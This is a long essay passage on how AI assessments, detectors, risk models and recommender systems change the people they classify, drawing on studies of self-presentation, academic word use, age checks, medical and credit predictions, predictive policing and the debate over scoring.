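In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse report twelve studies with 13,342 participants. They find that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI rather than a human to assess them, and they call this the AI assessment effect.

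The researchers began with a pilot on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. They posted two ads for an event planner, identical except for whether they listed an AI or a human as the assessor. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 278 applicants averaged 4.41 for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 for the human-assessed one. This is weak evidence, because most of the 1,861 freelancers they invited never applied, and the AI-assessed job may just have attracted more analytical people. The researchers also asked applicants to describe themselves in a way that would "convince" the AI or the recruiter, which came close to asking them to adjust their answers.

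Study 1 avoided the first problem by assigning people at random. The researchers asked 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college, where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. They did not specify the task, so it could not suggest that logic would work better than intuition. On a seven-point scale, people in the AI group rated their approach as more analytical than people in the human group did (an average of 6.00 versus 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82).

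People described themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them than when they expected a human, but that difference alone doesn't show which group was distorting its answers. People might be playing down their analytical side for a human instead of playing it up for an AI. Study 3 therefore included a group who described themselves without any mention of assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, while people expecting a human averaged 5.60 and people expecting an AI averaged 5.85. Both kinds of assessment raised the average, but AI assessment raised it more than twice as much. The researchers treat 5.42 as an approximation of the truth, though people can also flatter themselves when nobody is assessing them.

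A shift of a quarter of a point can change who gets a job if many people are close to the cutoff. When Goergen and colleagues applied a cutoff of 6 to the answers in Study 3, 27 percent of participants would have been selected only under AI assessment. That figure probably overstates the effect, because participants answered the two surveys at least four days apart and some people's answers would have crossed the cutoff regardless of who was assessing them. A better measure would subtract the people who passed only under human assessment.

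The shift also seems to be temporary. Participants who expected an AI judge in the first survey and a human in the second described themselves as less analytical the second time. The experiments show people changing how they present themselves to a particular judge, and changing back within days. They don't support de Bellis's stronger claim, quoted in the University of St.Gallen's research summary *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), that "We become what we believe AI wants to see".

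### Responding to a belief about the system

Goergen and colleagues argue that the effect comes from a common belief that AI gives weight to analytical qualities and not emotional ones. In Study 1, people believed this much more about the AI than about the human. But a correlation between the belief and the answers can't show that one causes the other, so the researchers also tried to change the belief.

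In a task with real consequences, participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves, knowing that the result could get them into an exclusive pool of research participants. The researchers added up the positions of the four analytical attributes. The total is 10 if all four come first and 26 if all four come last, so a lower number means a more analytical self-description. The table shows the median total in each group.

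| Study | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 16 | None |
| 5a | 20 | 18 | 20 (AI, after considering the opposite) |
| 5b | 20 | 19 | 21 (AI, after considering its intuitive abilities) |
| 6 | 20 | 18 | 19 (AI first, then a human decides) |

In Study 5a, the third group had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. The AI assessment effect disappeared in this group, whose rankings were statistically indistinguishable from those of people expecting a human. In Study 5b, participants read that it is a misjudgment to think algorithms can't process emotions, and had to give a reason why this one might focus on emotions. They then presented themselves as slightly *less* analytical than people did for a human. Some may just have taken the hint about what to emphasise, but that also supports the explanation, because the hint changed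 only their beliefs about the assessor.

In the formal model of strategic classification, people respond to a rule that the decision-maker has announced. People who know an AI is judging them respond instead to a guess about the rule, and the guess can distort the data whether or not it is right. Suppose Dana applies for a job and would normally answer 5 on the analytical scale, but answers 6 because an AI will read it. The higher answer gives Dana an advantage if the AI favors analytical people and may lose Dana the job if it favors warm people, but the employer's records contain a 6 either way. If a popular article then convinces applicants that AI prefers warm people, the next year's answers will shift the other way, although neither the AI nor the kind of people applying has changed.

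Knowing more about AI did not seem to protect people from this. In Study 2, the researchers tested whether the effect depended on AI literacy, attitudes to AI, personality and other traits, using a sample of 1,166 Americans chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Only age made a statistically significant difference. The effect was stronger among younger people, but with so many traits tested, that result could be due to chance.

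Most of the twelve studies asked people to imagine an application, and all the main results concern how people described themselves. Even in the ranking task, which had real stakes, nobody checked whether participants went on to work more analytically. The studies are good evidence that announcing an AI assessor changes what people report about themselves. They don't test the second half of the loop, in which those reports change how candidates are judged, because no employer retrained a model on the answers or changed its idea of a good candidate.

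### Working for an AI judge

People can change their work as well as their self-descriptions when they know an AI is judging them. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to caption 20 photographs of daily life. They told some participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions and others that a graduate student would. Each caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its photograph earned a dollar.

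People writing captions for ChatGPT to judge wrote longer ones than people writing for a human judge, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, and took slightly less time. They also pasted text into 20.1 percent of their captions, compared with 10.4 percent among people writing for a human. Pasting is an imperfect sign of outside help, but it suggests people were more willing to use a chatbot when no human would judge the result.

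It is less clear whether the people writing for ChatGPT wrote worse captions. ChatGPT and the graduate students each graded all the captions. ChatGPT gave lower marks to the ones written for ChatGPT, but the students gave them slightly higher marks. Only after the researchers adjusted for length did both prefer the captions written for humans. But the choice of judge had affected the length, so an employer can't tell from the adjusted result which group's captions were better overall.

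Participants also seem to have misjudged how they would be marked. An extra 100 characters raised the mark given by graduate students by about one point out of nine, but the mark given by ChatGPT by only half a point. Participants had therefore written more for ChatGPT, which gave less credit for length. Almog and colleagues suspect that participants expected humans to prefer something short and polished. If so, false beliefs about people can distort the data, just as false beliefs about AI can.

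### Writers and AI-text detectors

Many schools and universities check for cheating with AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a chatbot wrote a piece of text. A high score can get a student into serious trouble. In a YouGov poll reported in Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026), three-quarters of British students who use AI felt stressed that a detector might wrongly flag their work. A company that sells support services to students commissioned the poll.

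Some students change what they write because of AI detectors. Jacobs, in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, describes a pupil who replaced the word "devoid" after a checker flagged an essay on a Kurt Vonnegut story. In To Vima's *students are humanizing their writing by putting it through ai*, a 16-year-old says he decided to run essays he had written himself through a detector before handing them in. These are individual accounts, so they don't establish how common such behavior is.

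Students also have little chance of working out what a detector rewards. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on papers by non-native English speakers, before and after professional editing. Individual detectors wrongly labelled anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the human-written texts as AI. The same edits raised the score on some detectors and lowered it on others. A student who edits an essay to improve its score on one detector may therefore worsen its score on another.

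Warning people about AI detection hardly changed their writing in the one experiment that directly tested it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available, and warned about half of them that an AI detector would analyse their writing. Most people in both groups pasted the chatbot's text almost word for word. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the median overlap was 0.953 for the warned writers and 0.978 for the others. Vocabulary, sentence length and use of contractions were also similar in the two groups.

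Tabach then showed pairs of these texts to 251 judges, who picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54 percent of the time. Tabach takes this as a small but real effect, but the statistical test treats nearly 2,000 judgments of only 41 texts as independent. Excluding one warned writer, who never used the chatbot, lowers the figure to 52 percent. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest change, and the writers had nothing to lose if the detector caught them.

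### The rise and fall of "delve"

Academic papers provide better large-scale evidence. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate", became much more common in research writing. Researchers call these marker words. In March and April 2024, several widely read studies named some of them.

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracks monthly word counts in abstracts on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers. The words best known as signs of chatbot writing began to decline in April 2024, while less notorious ones such as "significant" kept rising. Geng and Trotta infer that scientists kept using chatbots but removed the words that might give them away. This takes little effort, since a chatbot told to avoid four such words while revising abstracts used them less, though it did not stop altogether.

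The drop also appears in the full text of papers. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) studied every paper from the largest conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. But "underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23.

Kosch and colleagues argue that newer chatbots, rather than authors, stopped using some of these words, since authors who were hiding their use of AI would presumably have avoided all of them. But an author who had heard only about "delve" would have had no reason to avoid "underscore". Geng and Trotta's explanation fits the first part of the decline better, because it began in April 2024 and GPT-4o, the new model that others have blamed, came out in May. We can't use timing to explain what happened over the next two years,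 because authors and chatbots were both changing. If AI companies removed the words because they had become embarrassing, publicity still caused the decline, even if authors didn't change how they wrote.

Other evidence suggests that many writers adapt very little. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, finds that marker words as a group averaged 81.8 percent above their earlier trend from March 2023 to December 2025. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who edited AI drafts to match their own style seldom removed marker words. They removed 23 percent of the em dashes, perhaps because these are a better-known sign of AI. Yet at the conference that Kosch and colleagues studied, the use of dashes as punctuation rose by about 70 percent in 2026, to its highest level in more than forty years. The increase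 comes from only one year's papers, but it seems unlikely if writers were carefully hiding the signs of AI.

### Changing the measure

Researchers have already had to change how they estimate AI use because some marker words have become less common. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) relies on marker words that seem unaffected by the publicity. Many are ordinary words, such as "potential" and "these", which would not make a reader suspicious.

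*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) estimates AI use from marker words and allows the strength of that signal to change over time. It estimates how common these words are in AI-assisted writing from 392 papers whose authors admitted using AI. Such papers used marker words at 3.5 times the ordinary rate in 2023, but only 1.5 times by 2026. The estimated share of papers written with AI help rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 87 percent in the first half of 2026. The estimates depend heavily on how common these words would have become without chatbots.

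A simplified example shows why the correction matters. Suppose 20 percent of papers are AI-assisted and use marker words at 3.5 times the ordinary rate. Across all papers, the average is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.5 times the ordinary rate.

Later, 90 percent of papers are AI-assisted, but they use marker words at only 1.5 times the ordinary rate. The average is now

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.45.

An analyst who still assumed a rate of 3.5 would calculate that (1.45 − 1) / (3.5 − 1), or 18 percent, of papers were AI-assisted, and would report a slight fall in AI use when it had more than quadrupled.

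This comes close to a full looping effect. Researchers published the signs of AI writing, some of the signs faded, and other researchers revised their measures as a result. All three steps are well documented. That writers caused the fading is an assumption, and Saad and Ting's data can't test it because their model measures how much the signal has weakened, not why. The word counts also describe the literature as a whole and don't show that any particular author used AI. There is evidence that some students change their writing because of the detectors schools use, but little public evidence that companies have revised the software in response.

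### Age estimation on large platforms

Age-estimation systems sort far more people than AI-text detectors do, but there is less research on how people respond to age estimation. Some systems estimate age from a selfie. Others, like YouTube's, use signals such as what a person searches for and watches and how long they have had the account.

The best-documented response is to avoid the check. In July 2025, when British law began to require strong age checks for pornography and some other content, people found they could pass the face scan on the chat platform Discord by showing it a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. Others used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. According to Ofcom, the British regulator, daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the law took effect to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about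 900,000 by November. These figures can't show how many users were children or how many were adults unwilling to hand over a selfie or an identity document.

American data show a similar pattern for laws that require pornography sites to verify users' ages. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in states that had passed such laws with searches elsewhere. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches rose by 48 percent for a large site that did not comply and by 24 percent for VPNs. Most of these laws concern identity checks rather than AI estimates, so the study shows how people respond to age barriers in general.

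Some users borrow or buy another person's result. After the gaming platform Roblox began requiring age checks for chat in January 2026, *Wired* reported that people were selling age-verified accounts on eBay. Similarly, some people pay to be added to a stranger's credit card account to raise their own credit score.

It is well documented that platforms classify users by estimated age and treat them differently, and that some users get around the checks. It is only an assumption that teenagers watch different videos to look older to a model like YouTube's, and also an assumption that being treated as a child changes how they see themselves. Platforms can block a particular trick without changing what they mean by "under eighteen", and they rarely publish what they changed or why. YouTube could test the first assumption by comparing users who scored just above and just below its cutoff, to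 see whether those it treated as teenagers later changed what they watched. It would have to account for the teenage settings, which limit some of the videos YouTube recommends.

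## How hidden classifications change people who never learn of them

An adult whom YouTube's age model misclassifies as a teenager gets the teenage settings even if they have never heard of the model. This is the second way a classification can change people. Somebody acts on the category, and the action changes what happens to the person in it. The person doesn't have to know about the category or even be conscious.

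Computer scientists call a prediction performative when its use changes the data or outcomes it is meant to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones. The same prediction can be either, depending on what people do with it.

### A borrower charged for being risky

Suppose Dana asks to borrow $10,000 over three years. Most customers pay 10 percent interest, or about $323 a month. The lender's model classifies Dana as high-risk, so the lender offers a rate of 25 percent, or about $398 a month. Dana has $350 a month left after rent and food. Dana could have repaid the cheaper loan but defaults on this one, so the model's prediction looks correct in the lender's records.

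Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call this an outcome feedback loop in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They add that it becomes a loop only if the lender uses the outcome again, for instance by retraining its model on Dana's default. Until then it is classificatory feedback. Dana knows the interest rate but needn't know the model's prediction, and knowing it wouldn't lower the payments.

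Larger payments make default more likely. Andreas Fuster and Paul Willen studied American mortgages whose rates fell automatically with market rates after the 2008 financial crisis. They estimated that halving a borrower's monthly payment cut the risk of falling behind by more than half. This is good evidence because the cuts didn't depend on what lenders thought of the borrowers. But a surcharge for risk rarely doubles a payment (Dana's rises by 23 percent), so a score probably has a smaller effect. Lenders also have a real reason to charge risky borrowers more, because they have to cover the loans that go bad. But when a borrower defaults at 25 percent interest, the lender can't tell what would have happened at 10 percent.

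### A patient predicted to die

Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, describes an imaginary coma patient, Chris, whose brain tests predict death or lasting unconsciousness. The doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and Chris dies. Mertens sets out four conditions for a prediction to fulfil itself in this way, none of which requires Chris to know about the prediction: somebody believes it, somebody acts on it, the outcome is sensitive to that action, and the predicted outcome follows.

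The prediction may have changed the outcome, since Chris might have recovered with more time, or it may have changed only how and when Chris died. Mertens counts both cases as self-fulfilling because the hospital's records look the same in each. A doctor who is wrong about such patients never sees evidence of the mistake, and a hospital that checks its predictions against deaths will find them accurate.

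Doctors were making such decisions long before they had machine-learning models. In 2016 Jonathan Elmer and colleagues studied patients in the United States and Canada who reached hospital after a cardiac arrest. Of those who died there, a third had life support withdrawn within three days because doctors expected severe brain damage, although guidelines advised waiting longer. The researchers compared this group with similar patients whose treatment continued, and estimated that 26 percent of the group would have survived with continued treatment and 16 percent would have recovered reasonably well. The comparison wasn't randomized, and doctors may have seen signs of a poor outcome that weren't in the records, so these figures could be too high. Even if the true figures are half as large, many of the predictions were wrong, and nobody could have found that out from the individual cases.

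A model can turn such a mistake into a rule. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example involving ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. Its model, trained on data from 2015 to 2020, predicts a 9 percent chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a certain kind of stem-cell transplant. For the next five years these patients don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the prediction falls to 0 percent. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no recent records of these patients on ECMO that could show it.

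The rule also wrongly uses a patient's risk to measure the benefit of treatment. A patient whose chance of survival is 9 percent with ECMO and zero without it has more to gain than one whose chance is 80 percent either way.

As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less statistical weight to deaths that an earlier prediction may have influenced. Researchers could also look for patients whom doctors treated even though the model predicted a poor outcome. Both remedies leave the model with less data, and the second works only if some doctors ignore the model.

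### A warning that prevents the outcome

A hospital may also use a model to predict which patients will be back within a month of going home. Suppose it flags 100 patients and gives each a 30 percent risk. A nurse phones them, sorts out their medicines and books appointments, and only 18 return instead of the expected 30. The prediction was self-negating, as the hospital intended, because it prompted the care that kept some patients from returning.

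The model predicted 30 readmissions and there were 18, so an analyst who didn't know about the phone calls would conclude that it exaggerates risk. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same problem with warnings of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during an infection. If doctors respond to a warning with fluids and drugs and the patient's blood pressure holds, the warning counts as a false alarm. Staff may stop trusting the model, or the hospital may drop it, because its successful warnings were counted as errors.

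In the ECMO example, doctors respond to a predicted bad outcome by withdrawing treatment, while in the readmission example a nurse responds by giving extra help. A school could respond to Dana's "at risk" label in either way, by hiring a tutor for Dana or by giving the tutor to a student with better prospects.

### Accurate models that make patients worse off

Hospitals and regulators often judge a model in use by whether its predictions are still accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can pass this test while harming patients.

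In one hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its dying patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then treats only the patients predicted to survive that long, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

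The numbers below are invented, with 100 patients in each group.

| Tumour | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 (still treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 (no longer treated) |

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates have moved further apart, so the model seems to have improved even though twenty more people have died.

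van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, and it doesn't imply harm. What a change in AUC means depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Before | Now | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat those with good predictions | Harm | Benefit |
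| Treat no one | Treat those with good predictions | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre is in the first row. The readmission warning is in the last, where a falling AUC is good news.

Another common check is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 40 percent of the patients it gives a 40 percent chance of survival survive. The cancer centre's model would fail this check, since only 20 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours now live for six months. The obvious repair is to lower their prediction to 20 percent, which makes the model accurate again but leaves the patients untreated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it changed nobody's chances.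 Either it altered no decisions, or it altered them only for patients for whom the treatment made no difference.

These proofs cover a deliberately simple case, in which the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. The researchers used simulations and no patient data, so their results show that harmful models can look accurate but not how many hospitals have one. In some simulations with fairly ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of a harmful model rose by more than 0.1. As a safeguard, the researchers prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or wards and compares patients' outcomes with and without it. Such a trial would have caught the cancer centre's mistake.

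### Predictive policing

In the early 2010s American police departments began to buy software that forecast where crimes would happen. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined what it might do with biased records by running the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading product, on drug crimes that police had recorded in Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that people used drugs all over the city, but police had recorded most of the crimes in a few poorer, largely non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those areas day after day. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20 percent more crime, the algorithm's forecasts for those areas rose further.

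Danielle Ensign and colleagues explained the mechanism in 2018 with a simple mathematical model. In an even simpler version, two districts have equal amounts of crime, but one has 11 recorded crimes and the other has 10. Each day the police patrol the district with more recorded crimes and find one more there. After 100 days the first district has 111 recorded crimes and the second still has 10. Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents slow this process but don't stop it. They proposed giving a discovered crime less weight when officers were likely to have been in that district anyway.

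In these simulations, the loop works through the records, and nobody in either district changes their behaviour. In real life, though, an arrest can cause somebody to lose a job and make later offences more likely.

PredPol said it did not forecast drug crimes and relied on offences such as burglary, which victims usually report. In a Los Angeles trial published in 2018, the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they used maps drawn by human analysts. Two of the researchers had helped found PredPol, and the trial couldn't detect a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared. Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues (2021) showed in a simulation based on Bogotá that relying on victims' reports also causes errors, because people in some districts report a much smaller share of the crimes they suffer.

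It is also unclear whether the software worked. In 2023 The Markup, a news site, checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Los Angeles had stopped using the software in 2020. The simulations still show clearly how a runaway loop could happen, but none of these later studies found one in a police department.

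A hidden police list in Chicago provides more direct evidence. In 2013 the city's police department used a model to list the 426 residents with the highest estimated risk of being involved in a shooting. Jessica Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation compared them with similar people who weren't on the list. Those on it were no less likely to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects. If so, being on the list made people more likely to be arrested. Later versions of the model counted arrests towards a person's score.

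### Selective labels

Lenders' records have the same kind of gap as the police records in the two-district example. A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. An employer only finds out how good someone is at the job after hiring them, and officers who search only the cars a model flags will find drugs only in those cars. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem. "Label" here means the recorded outcome a model learns from, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", not a name for a kind of person.

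A lender is much more likely to notice when its model is too optimistic about applicants than when it is too pessimistic. If the model is too optimistic, the lender approves people who then default. But suppose the model predicts that 20 percent of people with short credit histories would default, when only 8 percent would. The lender refuses them all, so it never finds out how many would have repaid, and it can retrain the model every year without getting the data that would correct the error.

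The lender could find out by approving 100 of these applicants at random. It should expect about 20 defaults if the model is right and about 8 if it isn't. This costs money, and in some settings it would be wrong, since a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to improve its data. Bail researchers instead use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that courts often assign cases more or less by chance. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, so researchers can see some of the missing outcomes.

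People can also remove themselves from the data. Pagan and colleagues discuss voice assistants that understand native speakers better than people with foreign accents. Some users with foreign accents give up on the assistants after being misunderstood, so the company collects fewer recordings of those accents and its next version may understand them even less well. These users leave because the service is bad, without anyone telling them that they belong to a group.

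### Can people absorb a label they never see?

The way people are treated can change their debts, health or police record without their knowing why. It is harder to establish whether this treatment can also change how they see themselves. The best-known experiments concern advertising. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) argue in *An Audience of One* that an ad chosen to match someone's online behaviour can act as a label even if it doesn't describe them.

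In one experiment, described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then all saw the same ad for an invented restaurant serving "sophisticated" American food. The researchers told some students the ad was based on their browsing, told others it was based on their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the first group were more likely to think the ad implied they had sophisticated tastes, and more likely to say they would buy a discount voucher. In another experiment, people later donated more to an environmental cause if they believed an ad for a green product was based on their browsing.

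The effect depended on people believing that somebody had sorted them by their behaviour. The students who got no explanation were most like people classified by a hidden system, and the ad affected them less. So these experiments are evidence about labels that people infer, and if anything they count against the idea that an unnoticed label changes how people understand themselves. The label also had to be plausible. Ads for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors.

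Petro's master's thesis, *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (2020), tested a related idea with unflattering ads. It isn't a replication, because the ads, measures and question were all different. Petro showed people a flattering or unflattering ad for a fitness app and told them either that it was personalized or that it wasn't. A fifth group saw no ad. Among people who saw the unflattering ad, those told it was personalized rated their own appearance at 2.01 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.62 for those told it wasn't. People who saw no ad averaged 2.35, and none of the four ad groups differed significantly from them. The flattering ad had no clear effect either way. The study had only 120 participants, and overall, people told that their ad was personalized didn't rate it as significantly more personalized than people told it wasn't.

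The original findings therefore still need a close replication by another team, especially since similar results have not always held up. FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research*, a register of replication attempts for findings from the journal that published Summers and colleagues, lists failed attempts to replicate four findings from 2019 and 2020 alone.

Most people don't know what labels platforms have given them. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 74 percent of American Facebook users had not known that the site kept a list of their interests and traits for advertisers. After seeing their list, 59 percent said it described them accurately and 27 percent said it did not. Petro cites interviews in which people who found wrong interests on such lists tried to think of something they had done that would explain the errors. This suggests that a hidden label may start to affect how people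 see themselves when they discover it.

### Recommender feeds

A recommender system, the model that chooses what appears in a social media feed, constantly sorts people and rarely tells them how. Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* calls this covert classification and compares it to ordinary social life, where a person whom everybody treats as an expert may start to act like one without ever being called one. *Algorithmic Subjectivities* (Baumer, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that people become who they are partly through such interactions, rather than coming to the system with a finished self. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither work measures whether a feed changes anyone's identity.

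A platform can't tell from its own records whether a hidden classification has changed a person. Suppose Dana watches one video about jazz, the feed offers twenty more, and Dana watches ten. Dana may have become a jazz fan, or may just be watching what is there. Viewing time goes up in both cases. Pagan and colleagues treat these as separate loops, one that changes the person and one that changes only the recorded behaviour.

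In a 2023 experiment, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either an algorithmic feed or a chronological one. After seven weeks, people whom the researchers had moved to the algorithmic feed held somewhat more conservative opinions on several current issues, but their stated party allegiance had not changed significantly. A feed can therefore change people's opinions within weeks, but the experiment is weak evidence that it changes how they see themselves. Seven weeks may be too short for that, and party allegiance is an unusually stable part of American identity. A feed might have more influence on a teenager who is still deciding who to be. To test this, researchers would have to assign feeds at random and then ask participants about their identity months later, off the platform.

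### Does a score put people in a group?

Caste associations petitioned the census office because they could see their category and knew who else was in it. The sociologists Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman argued in 2022 that modern scoring makes this kind of organizing harder. Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues took up the argument in *Comment and Reply* (*Theory and Social Inquiry*, 2025), with a response from Krippner and Hirschman.

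Krippner and Hirschman compare credit scores with traditional car insurance. An insurer puts drivers into classes, such as unmarried women of 20 who have had driver training and drive for pleasure. Everyone in a class has the same listed traits and pays the same rate, so its members can recognise one another and complain together. A credit score adds up points for many attributes, so two people who score 640 may have nothing else in common. In the United States, women's groups fought insurers over gender for years, but their campaign against lenders faded soon after credit scoring arrived in the 1970s. The comparison can't isolate the effect of scoring, because Congress also banned sex discrimination in lending around then. Krippner and Hirschman reply that discrimination continued by other means and that scoring made it harder to see.

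Rogers Brubaker thinks they don't go far enough. He sees scoring as an alternative to classification, because it measures people on a scale and creates no classes. Lenders do set cutoffs, but Brubaker calls the result a "nonce-classification", one made for a single use. For loans that a person assesses by hand, Fannie Mae alone has had six minimum scores, from 620 to 720 depending on the loan. Brubaker also thinks that a spam filter, which engineers may call a classifier, only recognises instances of one thing and doesn't set up a lasting system of kinds like race or gender. He doesn't think the change frees people, since a perfectly impartial score could leave society just as unequal, and a more precise one could tie people's rewards even more closely to their recorded behaviour.

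Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy object that classes and attributes are two ways of presenting the same data. They use a table of car accidents that divides people into eight classes by sex, location and seat belt use. For rural women without seat belts, it lists 973 injured and 3,246 uninjured, so the odds of injury are about 0.30. An analyst can store that number as the risk of a class, or calculate it for each woman by combining the effects of her attributes, and get the same answer. Scores aren't unique to individuals either, since millions of people share each of the common FICO scores. Scores also produce labels, such as "subprime" and "bad credit", that people can apply to themselves. Fourcade and Healy think the real change is that companies now collect a constant stream of data on behaviour, and can present a score as the result of a person's own choices. This can be misleading,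 because many people's scores fell when banks cut credit card limits in the 2008 crisis, although they had done nothing different.

In their answer, Krippner and Hirschman withdraw the phrase "unique score" and say instead that the combination of attributes by which a person reaches the score is unique. They had written that people with the same score share an outcome but not a social experience, and they now accept that being refused credit is a shared experience. They also say that they made scoring sound too much like a bar to collective action, when they meant that it makes such action less likely.

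Krippner and Hirschman don't accept that classes and attributes are just two ways of presenting the same thing. Insurers had ways to price separate risk factors at the start of the twentieth century, but mostly kept their classes because of professional custom, regulation and the idea that members of a class share one another's risks. Even now, insurers that use machine learning tend to assign a driver to a class first and then adjust the price for behaviour. This is a good reply to the point that the two methods are mathematically equivalent, since what people can see and object to may differ greatly between equivalent calculations. But Krippner and Hirschman admit that insurance may be a special case.

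### What the dispute means for looping

If Brubaker is right, much of what AI systems do to people isn't looping in Hacking's sense. Dana's score can still cause Dana to default, and the lender can still retrain its model, but the score doesn't create a new kind of person for Dana to become or reject. This account fits a score that one lender calculates, uses once and never shows to anybody, but it fits "subprime" badly. The mainstream mortgage market used a cutoff of 620 for thirty years, long enough for a line on a scale to become a category that lenders, investors and borrowers all recognised.

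In Krippner and Hirschman's view, scoring weakens the part of the loop in which people push back together. Classifications still affect how people are treated, and they still get revised, but the model's owner makes the revisions, based on the data it collects. American activists could ask for a "Hispanic" box because they knew what the census form said, whereas people whom a model has grouped by several hundred features have no such form to read.

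Fourcade and Healy's view implies that a hidden category can start to loop once somebody exposes it. Facebook used to sort users by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from their activity on the site. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica showed that advertisers could use this category to choose who saw housing ads. Civil rights groups took legal action, and in a 2019 settlement Facebook agreed to remove the option for such ads. The users didn't have to discover the category themselves, but they needed journalists to find it and existing organizations to sue. The groups could also rely on laws against racial discrimination, which wouldn't help people whom a model had grouped by a trait that has no name.

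The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. With an explanation, Dana may be able to correct a mistake, but won't learn who else the lender treated the same way.

People who don't know how they were classified can sometimes find one another through the way they were treated. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay ruinous sums. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which claims to check, and the model's indicators included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Parents, lawyers and journalists fought the demands for years before the public learned how the model worked. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The parents could organise because each had received a demand they knew was wrong. A borrower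 who pays $75 a month too much gets no such letter and may never suspect that anyone else got a better offer.

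## What happens when a model is retrained on people it has changed

Lenders, schools and video platforms often retrain their models. Each version learns from people the previous version affected, and then affects the next group. Over the years, the predictions may settle down, swing back and forth, or keep growing. Which of these happens depends mainly on how strongly people's outcomes respond to the predictions.

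### Can a published forecast come true?

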